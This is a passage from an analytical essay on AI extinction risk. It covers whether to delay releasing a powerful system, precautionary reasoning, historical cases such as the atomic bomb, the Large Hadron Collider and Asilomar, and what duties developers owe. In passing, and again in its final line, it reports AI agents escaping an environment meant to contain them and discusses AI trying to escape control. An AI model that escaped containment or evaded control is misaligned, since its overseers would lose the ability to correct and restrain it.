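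The camps dispute different inputs. Sceptics about AI's abilities think 1 in 1,000 is too high. LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 per cent is close to the break-even point if waiting removes all the risk, and well below it if waiting removes a tenth. Yudkowsky thinks 1 in 1,000 is far too low, and he wouldn't expect anyone to remove the danger in a year. People who expect a rival to release a similar system anyway doubt that one company's delay would remove much risk. Accelerationists think 600,000 greatly understates what AI could do for patients, while present-harm critics tend to distrust such promises.

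### What a delay could cost

Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of AI, has recently made the most detailed case against waiting long. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, which comes to about 62 million a year. If AI could have prevented all those deaths, the break-even points in the example would change a great deal:

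| Lives lost by waiting a year | Share of the risk that waiting removes | Break-even chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | All | 0.0075% |
| 600,000 | A tenth | 0.075% |
| 62 million | All | 0.78% |
| 62 million | A tenth | 7.8% |

The median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration, with a P(doom) of 0.12 per cent, should wait in the first two rows but not in the last two. Someone who accepts machine-learning researchers' median answer of 5 per cent should wait in every row except the last. The potential benefits of AI medicine and the amount of safety a year's work would add can therefore matter as much as P(doom).

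Bostrom counts years of life as well as lives. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, launching raises average life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. But if AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit under the same formula would be 33 per cent.

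The choice is rarely between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also models how long to wait while safety improves. In his model, the best delay is usually a few years at most, and a low starting risk generally favours launching at once. In many cases, he advises reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He compares the decision to that of a patient who needs risky heart surgery and may die of the disease while waiting for a better surgeon.

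But a heart patient risks only one life and can refuse. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today, leaves out most of what they care about beyond their own wellbeing, and never mentions consent. Häggström thinks most people would reject even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom says he is leaving future generations for later work, so his result is a poor guide for anyone who thinks humanity's survival matters beyond the lives of people alive today.

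Economists have found that the answer varies just as widely when the benefit is wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers how long society should run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent annual chance of extinction. If people's satisfaction keeps rising with wealth, though ever more slowly, society should run it for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer if they survived a one-in-three chance of extinction. If satisfaction levels off towards a ceiling, as many standard economic models assume, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, society shouldn't start under either assumption.

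Jones finds one important exception. If AI also lowers the death rate, much larger risks can be worth taking, because additional lives saved don't lose value the way additional goods do. The case for hurrying therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth. Growth alone justifies those risks only for people who think wealth can make them better off without limit. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, similarly conclude that if society can't eliminate the risk of extinction, it may do better not to build such AI, unless satisfaction can grow without limit.

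### Paying to reduce the risk

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, apply the standard list of options from corporate risk management, in which a firm can tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to somebody else, or terminate the activity that causes it. They tentatively class runaway AI as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and argue that the response should be proportionate to the risk. They note that transferring the risk is a nice option for corporations but not for society.

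Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much reducing the risk could be worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head. Avoiding the example's 1 in 1,000 chance would still be worth $10,000. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he tries, even with no weight on future generations. In his central case, the figure is 15.8 per cent. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during Covid-19, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 per cent.

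His central case also assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half the risk that money can remove, and nobody has good evidence for that. If the risk is low and the spending achieves little, the best amount to spend in his model is zero. Still, a government that values these lives as highly as it values lives in road safety decisions would need to justify spending nothing on AI risk.

### When the odds are unknown

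If P(doom) is too unreliable to use, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, multiplying it by 8 billion people does not give a reliable estimate of expected deaths. Defenders of the precautionary principle have proposed several rules for such cases, some much stronger than others.

The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. In the AI example, this allows a delay but doesn't settle whether a delay that causes 600,000 deaths is cost-effective. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem quotes a much stronger version, under which people should phase out or significantly restrict any activity that could lead to catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism.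 This would require the developer to hold the system back, regardless of how many patients die.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls strong precaution "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. In the example, releasing the system might kill everyone, but waiting harms patients and might let a more careless company release a dangerous system first. A rule against any option with a plausible route to catastrophe would forbid both releasing and waiting.

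The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to avoid this by limiting when people should guard against the worst case. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), he adapts conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice and adds a requirement that the threats be realistic. The conditions are roughly these:

- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- people care relatively little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option secures;
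- the other options could have unacceptable results;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic, not merely conceivable.

The complaint that P(doom) is guesswork is usually raised against restrictions, but anyone who makes it has already accepted one condition for worst-case reasoning, that the probability estimates are unreliable. Nearly everybody also accepts the condition that the worst outcome, extinction, is unacceptable. The camps disagree about the other two conditions, that people care little about the gains and that the threat is realistic. Bostrom would deny that people care little about the gains when those might include centuries of healthy life. Sceptics such as Kaplan, who compares extinction by AI to an alien landing, would deny that the threat is realistic.

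*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's single principle. These practices seem closer to how engineers manage danger, though navigators can draw on a long record of shipwrecks.

Sunstein himself defends a narrower form of precaution. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) argues that it makes sense to take precautions against worst cases when catastrophe is possible. People sometimes fail to grasp how large the expected loss is, and politicians put off measures that cost money now but bring benefits in the distant future. Sunstein also distinguishes risks with known odds from uncertainty, where the odds are unknown. But in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions AI, he warns that eliminating the worst case can impose high costs, create uncertain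 risks of its own, or prevent large benefits, even "miracles". This warning raises most of the questions about patients and rivals again, but his position still rules out ignoring extinction just because nobody can calculate its probability.

A government can also be cautious without giving all the weight to the worst case. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the better basis for precaution is risk-avoidance, meaning that people give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds. If a government gave extinction ten times the weight that its probability alone would justify, the break-even chance in the example would fall from 0.0075 to 0.00075 per cent. The government would then wait in some cases where a simple count of expected deaths favours release, but it would still choose release if the chance of extinction were low enough.

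### Can a chance be too small to count?

Adding up expected losses has a well-known weakness, which Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging in 2007. Suppose an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises in return to save an enormous number of lives by magic. However small you think the chance is that he's telling the truth, he can name a number of lives large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

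Critics think the doom camp is trying the same trick. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, takes up the objection because it threatens his own principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. If tiny probabilities count, people could use the principle to prohibit almost anything. Price replies that experts' estimates for AI are very far from tiny. The example's 1 in 1,000 is also far higher than the chance that a stranger has magic powers.

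Price's reply is good but incomplete, because a mugger can also claim a high probability. The warning about AI differs from the mugger's claim only if there are good reasons to believe it, so Price has to rely on the expertise of the people giving it. LeCun is also an expert, and Price's reply won't persuade anyone who accepts LeCun's figure.

The size of the stakes matters as well. With 8 billion lives at risk, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, and nobody would delay useful medicine to avoid that. Pascal's mugging works only if the stakes can grow without limit, as they can when people count all future generations. Häggström cites Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. If only people alive today count, the same reduction saves 80 expected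 lives. Häggström fears extinction too, but he wrote in 2016 that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking Bostrom's claim literally.

One could instead ignore every chance below some limit, such as one in a million. This would rule out the mugger's threat, while the risk facing the developer in the example would still count. But companies could evade such a limit by splitting up a risk. If they released 10,000 systems, each with just under a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the total risk would be about 1 per cent, but every release would fall below the limit.

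Price offers a stricter standard from aviation. About one in 10 million commercial flights has a serious accident, and he regards that rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from an AI that might wipe out humanity. With 8 billion people, that risk equals 800 expected deaths. In the example, a developer who followed this standard would give up 600,000 lives to avoid a risk equivalent to 801 expected deaths. The standard makes sense as a threshold for investigating a danger, but not as a rule for when to stop it, because it doesn't account for the harm stopping would do.

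### Would the bomb set fire to the air?

Physicists have had to decide more than once whether an experiment might destroy the world. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the atomic bomb, asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each reaction released enough energy to start the next, fusion would spread around the planet. His colleague Hans Bethe did the calculations and concluded that this wouldn't happen.

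The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945. A year later Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in the report *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They compared the energy that fusion would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were always greater, so the reaction would die out. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

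The best-known number in the story is much less well supported. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had led the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, but it was slightly lower. Bethe later rejected this, saying that the physics had made ignition impossible rather than improbable. The 1946 report gives no such probability. If Compton did apply that limit, he was prepared to accept about 7,000 expected deaths, since roughly 2.3 billion people were then alive.

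Nuclear weapons designers were right that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but they seriously underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo test in 1954. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recounts that the bomb was meant to yield 4 to 8 megatons and yielded 15. The designers understood the theory, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The fallout irradiated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

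The bomb project resembles AI development in some uncomfortable ways. The people who judged the danger were also building the device, worked in secret, and feared that a rival would build it first. But their question was much easier to answer, because gains and losses of energy follow known laws, so a calculation could rule out the whole mechanism. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting which aims a trained system will pursue, or whether people could stop it.

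### The collider and the chance of a mistake

The Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together at nearly the speed of light, raised similar fears before it started up in 2008. Critics worried that it might create a black hole that would swallow the earth. They also worried about strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert everything it touched into more of itself, and about a bubble of "true vacuum" that would spread and make the universe uninhabitable.

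The main answer to all these fears was that cosmic rays have been hitting the moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, without destroying them. One analysis used this kind of reasoning to put the risk from strange matter at an earlier American collider below two in a billion for each year of operation.

Ord and colleagues accept that such figures may follow from the arguments behind them, but point out that the arguments could be wrong. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the safety argument is sound, then:

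P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe would be one in a thousand if it were flawed. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

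A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw isn't pessimistic. One statistical estimate suggests that if all journals scrutinised papers as closely as the best ones do, they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The strange-matter analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in the reasoning. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their repaired argument gave an even lower risk, but by then the American collider had been running for five years on a flawed safety case.

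The idea could lead to absurd conclusions, since nobody can be completely certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible mechanism by which it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. They add that even if their own reasoning has a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, the one-in-a-billion risk estimate should still rise to about one in 10 million.

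The black-hole review for the new collider, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, was better protected against mistakes because it used three arguments, each covering the failure of the one before. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they probably couldn't shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar ones harmlessly. If that was wrong too, any that could consume the earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The review gave no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano later spoke of less than 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far smaller than the chance of a mistake in the reasoning. Ord and colleagues wanted more analysis before the collider ran. It has since run for years without causing any of the feared catastrophes,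 but that can't show whether the risk was one in a billion or one in a million.

Like the collider's safety reviews, AI developers could offer several independent arguments and let outsiders look for flaws in them. But they have no equivalent of the cosmic ray evidence, which showed that similar collisions had already happened billions of times in nature without harm. Waiting for another review of the collider would also have done little harm beyond delaying discoveries in physics, whereas delaying AI might lead to deaths it could have prevented.

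Ord and colleagues' formula makes little difference to someone whose P(doom) is already 5 per cent, since a mistake could have made that estimate too high or too low, but it can matter a lot to someone who says 0.01 per cent. If this person sees a 5 per cent chance that their reasoning is flawed, and thinks the risk would be 5 per cent in that case, their overall estimate should be about 0.26 per cent. That is enough to justify the year's delay in the original example even if waiting removes only a tenth of the risk. If they think that flawed reasoning would leave a risk of only 0.1 per cent, their overall estimate should be about 0.015 per cent, and they should wait only if the delay would remove at least half of the risk.

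## Do developers bear a special moral responsibility?

A calculation of expected deaths can show that somebody ought to hold back a dangerous AI system, but not whether that responsibility belongs to the company that trained the system, to governments, to the customers who use it, or to nobody in particular.

Experts mostly assign responsibility for AI risks to companies and governments. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds, letting them read one another's anonymous reasons and revise their answers. The experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing 24 risks, from discrimination to misalignment. Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 on nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received similar ratings. The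 public mostly received a 2 or 3, although the experts thought the public and AI users were the most vulnerable.

However, the survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence, so a company could get a high rating for having the right skills, regardless of its obligations. Those obligations depend on which facts about developers create a duty. The five candidates are that developers create the risk, know most about it, are best placed to reduce it, profit from it, and impose it on people who never agreed to it.

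### Creating the risk and knowing about it

Most people think it's worse to push somebody into a river than to fail to pull them out. If an asteroid were heading for the earth, an AI company would have no more duty to stop it than any other rich company. But it has a stronger duty to prevent harm from its own AI system, because it made the system.

An AI agent's independence doesn't obviously relieve its developers of responsibility. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that someone is often responsible for what an autonomous agent does, even when nobody seems to be, because agents work in collaboration with people. Developers decide, for example, how much supervision an agent should have. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, Google accepted some responsibility.

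The remoteness of the risk is a bigger difficulty, because if the sceptics are right, developers haven't created any risk of extinction. But whether an act is risky depends on what people can reasonably know at the time. Firing a gun into a dark forest is dangerous even if nobody is there. The strength of this ground for responsibility therefore depends on how strong the evidence of danger is.

Developers' knowledge is a narrower ground for special responsibility. They see unreleased systems and failed tests before anyone else, so they have a duty to share evidence about their own systems. But they have no special knowledge of whether people could control a future superintelligence, so what they know gives others little reason to accept their forecasts about it.

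Professional ethics already includes such a duty. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals, requires its members to follow a code of ethics (ACM, 2018). Members should report signs of risk that might result in harm, disclose a system's limitations and potential problems to the appropriate parties, and take "extraordinary care" over risks in machine learning. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it frequently, so under the code, unpredictability is a reason for more care. According to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), the code also urges companies not to market some products whose ill effects they can't reduce.

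The code is weaker than it sounds, because it binds individual members rather than their employers and doesn't specify how probable a harm must be before it counts. It warns that capricious or misguided reports of risk can also be harmful. Still, it gives an engineer a reason to object that doesn't depend on the employer's permission. *Excuses, excuses*, an article on the professional identity of AI developers, argues that the industry can't justify treating developers as marginal moral agents while depending on their work.

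A duty based only on what a developer knows would give it a reason not to look for risks, since a developer that ran no tests would have nothing to disclose. The duty therefore has to include finding the risks that a competent developer could reasonably discover.

### Being able to reduce the risk

One AI model can help people carry out cyberattacks, spread disinformation and design weapons, so a safeguard built into the model can reduce several dangers at once. Saeri and colleagues point out that users and the businesses that deploy a model may act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the worst harms. Their experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from misalignment by 2030 at about 17 per cent if companies and governments carry on as now, and 9 per cent if they take cost-effective precautions. (Catastrophic here can mean $100 billion in losses, which is a long way from extinction.)

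The remoteness of these risks both strengthens and weakens the case for a special responsibility. If a harm would be irreversible, developers can't wait to see it and then fix it, which makes their early access more important. But nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and a company can't have a duty to do something impossible, although it can still decline to build such a system.

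Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that precautions could make things worse. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher without preventing the fall. Giving it to her would be irresponsible, because she would fall from a greater height. Similarly, if AI is certain to fail eventually, safety measures that postpone the failure until AI is more powerful could turn a survivable accident into a disaster.

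The argument works if its premises are true, but the premise that failure is certain is very strong, and Cappelen and colleagues consider several ways to resist the conclusion. Engineers might improve safety faster than the danger grows, or limit the damage when a system fails, as a net would for the climber. A more serious first failure might also teach people more than a minor one would, which would help prevent later ones. The chalk represents measures that allow development to continue, whereas a test that persuades a company to stop is more like telling the climber to come down.

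### Profiting from the risk

A company that profits from a dangerous activity usually ought to pay for the harm it does. It can compensate people for a chemical leak but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. The duty also doesn't depend on profit, since a charity that released the same AI system as a company would put people in the same danger.

There is still reason to distrust the company's judgement of its own case. Executives face the same risk of death as everyone else, but they get an unusually large share of the gains. Someone who stands to make $10 billion might accept a 1 per cent chance of death that a neighbour who stands to make nothing would refuse. Saunders, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI for three years, therefore argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that people without a financial interest should take part in any decision that might risk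 disaster. He also thinks that people who have spent years building something and making it safe struggle to think critically about its dangers.

### Imposing the risk on people who never agreed

Consent seems to be the most demanding ground for developers' responsibility, since nobody asked 8 billion people whether they wanted to take this chance. But people constantly impose small risks on one another, and nobody could drive if everyone could veto such risks. Decker points out in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that we might run somebody over on the way to work or give them the flu by talking to them.

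Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, tries to explain what makes some of these risks acceptable. Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, starts from a right not to have other people put us at risk, and asks when something can override it. He considers five rules, each meant to repair the one before:

| One person may expose another to a risk only if... | Problem |
|---|---|
| a greater benefit to somebody outweighs it | One person's gain could justify endangering another |
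| a greater benefit to the person at risk outweighs it | This would stop all car traffic |
| as above, or both belong to a group who share the risk and all gain from the arrangement | People couldn't trade different risks, such as pollution from two factories whose products each other's neighbours use |
| the risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage | A privileged class could leave nearly all the danger to workers who barely gain |
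| that system is also equitable | Hansson's preliminary answer, which he says needs more detail |

Driving can pass the last rule because people who accept the risk from other drivers are usually allowed to drive too, or at least benefit from buses and deliveries. AI is harder to fit because a farmer in Malawi would face the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in San Francisco, but might get very little in return. If AI brought cheap cures to everyone, as accelerationists expect, the exchange could be fair to her too. But that would depend partly on prices, public health systems and laws that an AI company doesn't control, so the company can't make the risk acceptable just by being careful.

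On Hansson's approach, a company can't justify endangering the farmer just by showing that total benefits exceed total risks. It has to explain why it's acceptable to endanger her in particular. He sees a similar clash in the argument over nuclear power, where supporters stress how small the risk is and opponents object to the act of risking a calamity.

It's less clear how small a risk must be for this right to stop applying. Hansson cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who objected to setting a probability limit on the grounds that a theory of rights that forbids stealing even a penny has no principled way to allow a slight chance of serious harm.

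Smith (2024), in *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition*, suggests distinguishing how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. Roughly, a harm is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation. Suppose using a toaster has a one-in-a-million chance of burning down the neighbour's house, because the wiring might be faulty. Now suppose somebody secretly enters the neighbour in a lottery that kills one entrant in a million. The probabilities are the same, but the lottery could kill the neighbour while working as intended.

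For AI, this would shift the argument from P(doom) to how a loss of control would happen. If present training methods regularly produce aims that nobody intended, a loss of control might need no more explanation than a losing ticket. If it would take a string of freak failures, it would need a special explanation, and AI would be closer to the toaster. This seems a helpful way to think about remote risks, but it can't be complete, because a large enough chance of a freak failure is also a good reason to stop.

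### Is the duty too vague, or somebody else's?

Critics can object that nobody has a duty to prevent a harm that nobody can specify. A developer can't design a safeguard against "something terrible", and almost any precaution might turn out to be essential or useless.

This is a good objection to requiring a company to guarantee safety, but the company can still have a duty to investigate. Hansson argues that decision-makers shouldn't ignore preliminary signs of danger just because they fall short of scientific proof. A chemical company, for example, may have reason to change a process long before toxicologists consider the hazard established. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* similarly argues that designers have to think ahead if a technology is likely to do serious harm before people can develop remedies. It admits that we aren't very good at predicting complex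 social changes, and notes that discriminatory algorithms have so far done less harm than the literature might suggest. That could mean that early warnings helped prevent harm or that they were exaggerated.

Another objection is that this is the government's job. According to openparliament.ca, Bengio told Canadian legislators that avoiding the catastrophic cases is a job for public policy, since researchers disagree about which future to expect. One expert consulted by Saeri and colleagues gave governments even more responsibility than private companies, because governments are ultimately responsible for protecting the public. Governments can make rules that bind every competitor, and in a democracy they have at least some claim to act for the people at risk.

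But one party can be responsible without making the others less so. An airline must maintain its aircraft even though the state inspects them, and the inspector depends on the airline's records. Deployers have duties too. A hospital that uses a model for decisions it was never fit to make should answer for the result. Deployers can't answer for what happens before they get the model, though, as in the Hugging Face incident, which happened while the agents were still being tested.

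Present-harm critics object instead that companies owe this effort to people they're already hurting. Loi and colleagues reject any calculation in which a benefit elsewhere can simply outweigh a violation of somebody's basic rights. A company does owe its actual victims a remedy, which gives them a claim that possible victims lack. But a company that has poisoned a river can't refuse to repair its leaking dam by saying that it owes the money to people who are already ill. It owes both the remedy and the repair, and can take the money from its other projects. Loi and colleagues' emphasis on rights also gives them a reason to accept Hansson's starting point, which protects people alive now and doesn't require multiplying harms by the number of people in future generations.

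### "If we stop, someone worse will build it"

Cautious developers often defend themselves by arguing that advanced AI is coming anyway, so it's better for careful people to build it. This replacement argument can be sound. Suppose a reckless company will certainly build a system with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful company could build one with a 5 per cent chance, and if it joins the race, it has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first. Joining lowers the overall risk from 10 per cent to 7.5.

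That calculation leaves out the careful company's effect on the race. If the extra competition raises the risk from each system by half, to 7.5 and 15 per cent, the overall risk rises to 11.25 per cent. The careful company would then have made the world less safe, even though its system is still the safer of the two.

The argument therefore justifies building only under fairly demanding conditions, several of which Saunders proposes as rules for anyone in a race:

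- The rival really would build it, and about as soon. A company should check this rather than "race its own shadow".
- The rival would be substantially worse, and people outside the company can see why.
- Taking part doesn't add more danger, by speeding up the race or spreading dangerous methods, than the company's care removes.
- The company has seriously tried alternatives, such as negotiating.
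- It has written down when it would stop, and has a plan for doing so.

Saunders draws the last condition from the Manhattan Project, which many scientists joined for fear that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left once it was clear that Germany wouldn't, but most of his colleagues stayed even though that reason for joining was gone. Saunders thinks an AI company could stop without sending everyone home, by working on making its models more reliable instead of more capable.

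Critics usually reply that every rival can make the same argument. If five companies each build because they think they're the most careful, at least four are wrong. Each can also cite the other four as proof that AI is coming anyway, although all five might have preferred that nobody build it.

This doesn't refute the argument, because one of the five may be right. But trustworthy and untrustworthy companies can both say that the alternative is worse, so a company's own assurance is worth very little, and outsiders need to be able to check it. Anyone who uses the argument is also committed to supporting restraint that would bind everybody. A company that says it builds only because others will undermines its own excuse if it then opposes a workable rule that would stop the others too.

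### Are cautious builders hypocrites?

Building a technology one fears isn't hypocritical in itself. Amodei would be a hypocrite if he held that nobody should build advanced AI and made an exception for himself. If he holds that careful companies should build it if careless ones would otherwise do so, he can follow his principle and still be wrong about the facts.

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who split the argument for AI risk into six premises, shows how uncomfortable this position can be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy Going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained why he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He wrote that technology like Anthropic's has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He also thought that nobody, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building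 superintelligence safely, and that the benefits of superintelligence didn't currently justify the danger. He favoured preventing everyone from building it until people understood far better how to do so safely.

Readers asked why Anthropic's lobbying didn't reflect views like these, which many of its employees seemed to share. They also asked why Carlsmith would accept company shares, which might lose value if he recommended stopping. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to donate money and partly for his own security and freedom, but to keep reconsidering the decision.

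He also thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own. Readers asked what would prompt this, and one quoted Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself. Karnofsky would stop if an AI that could do unlimited harm showed concrete signs of wanting to. If nobody could tell what it wanted, he would ask whether a pause would persuade governments and rivals to act or whether they would ridicule it.

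That is a sensible question, but a company could use it to put off stopping indefinitely, since there will nearly always be a rival who might laugh. Saunders's demand for written conditions is therefore safer. The hypocrisy charge is most convincing against a company that keeps citing its rivals but won't say what would make it stop, though even then it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

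### Does a worried chief executive owe more?

Suppose two companies train equally dangerous systems. One chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and the other at zero. If a company's duties grew with its chief executive's estimate, the first company would have to spend heavily on safety while the second could spend nothing. Executives would soon learn to give lower estimates or none at all.

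A company's obligations are a separate matter from how much blame its chief executive deserves. Suppose two drivers have equally worn brakes. One suspects that his are failing, and the other has never had his checked. Both have a duty to get them checked. The first is more reckless if he drives on, but ignorance doesn't excuse the second, because a quick inspection would have revealed the problem.

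So the duty should follow the evidence available to a competent developer, and the standard of evidence should rise with the stakes. Hansson gives the example of a man who opens a revolver, sees that it's empty, and says he knows it isn't loaded. If someone else then points it at the man's head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse. Similarly, a chief executive who is sure that AI is harmless may bet his own money on it, but needs a much better reason to risk other people's lives. Even LeCun puts the risk above zero, and the machine-learning researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed gave a median of 5 per cent, so anyone who says the risk is zero is claiming to know that both estimates are wrong.

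An executive's stated belief still matters in a more limited way. Saunders thinks the expected benefits of a dangerous step should perhaps be ten times the expected harms, to allow for mistakes, and that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably be too high to accept. Amodei's estimate of 25 per cent is 250 times that chance, even if it covers some outcomes short of extinction. Because he has given such a figure, he can't plead ignorance, and he owes the public an explanation of why he builds AI anyway. An honest sceptic who has studied the question deserves less blame than someone who expects disaster and carries on, but has the same duty to carry out tests.

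Executives who speak frankly about AI risks will probably keep getting more criticism than those who dismiss the risks, because their own words can be quoted against them. Journalists and legislators could reduce this disparity by pressing dismissive executives just as hard for their evidence.

### What could a sceptic accept?

Much of what the doom camp asks of developers doesn't depend on its predictions:

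| Duty | What someone has to believe to accept it |
|---|---|
| Test systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour | New systems sometimes surprise their makers |
| Disclose the results and report serious incidents | Outsiders can catch mistakes that insiders miss |
| Stop when warning signs appear | Those signs would be real evidence of danger |
| Delay a release without any warning sign | The chance of catastrophe is high enough to outweigh what people lose by waiting |
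| Don't build superintelligence | The danger is large, tests would probably miss it or reveal it too late, and staying out would reduce it |

Sceptics should find the third duty easier to accept than it looks. If they're right that AI won't try to escape control, the warning signs will rarely appear and developers will rarely have to act on their promise to stop. Sceptics could fairly worry about false alarms, so developers and critics would need to agree on the signs in advance. A sceptic might also want a broken safeguard repaired without thinking that it threatened humanity.

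Saunders ranks the possible evidence that an AI system is safe from mathematical proof, which he thinks is unattainable, down to "vibes", a feeling that the system is probably fine. Extensive but unsuccessful attempts to make the system show dangerous abilities rank in between. When the risk is catastrophic, he considers it unacceptable to find dangerous behaviour and patch only that instance, because a developer who doesn't understand the cause can't know how many similar problems remain.

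Yudkowsky disagrees with nearly everyone else about the last duty in the table. His argument depends on the premise that testing won't be enough, because a developer that could count on testing to warn it in time would have much less reason not to start.

### The biologists who stopped

At least once, scientists have paused their own research before it hurt anyone. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. A colleague, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists, including James Watson, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability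 to make toxins, and those that would combine DNA from animal viruses with DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

The scientists who called for a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments had no proof of danger and no agreed estimate of its probability. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for some work researchers were to use bacteria too weak to survive outside it. The participants agreed to put off the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the American government issued binding guidelines for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

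This is good evidence that scientists can accept the first three duties in the table without settling how likely disaster is. It's much weaker evidence that companies would give up building something. The pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. Most of the researchers depended on public grants, and the first big biotechnology companies didn't exist yet. The biologists also knew fairly well what containment required, whereas OpenAI's agents got out of an environment meant to contain them.

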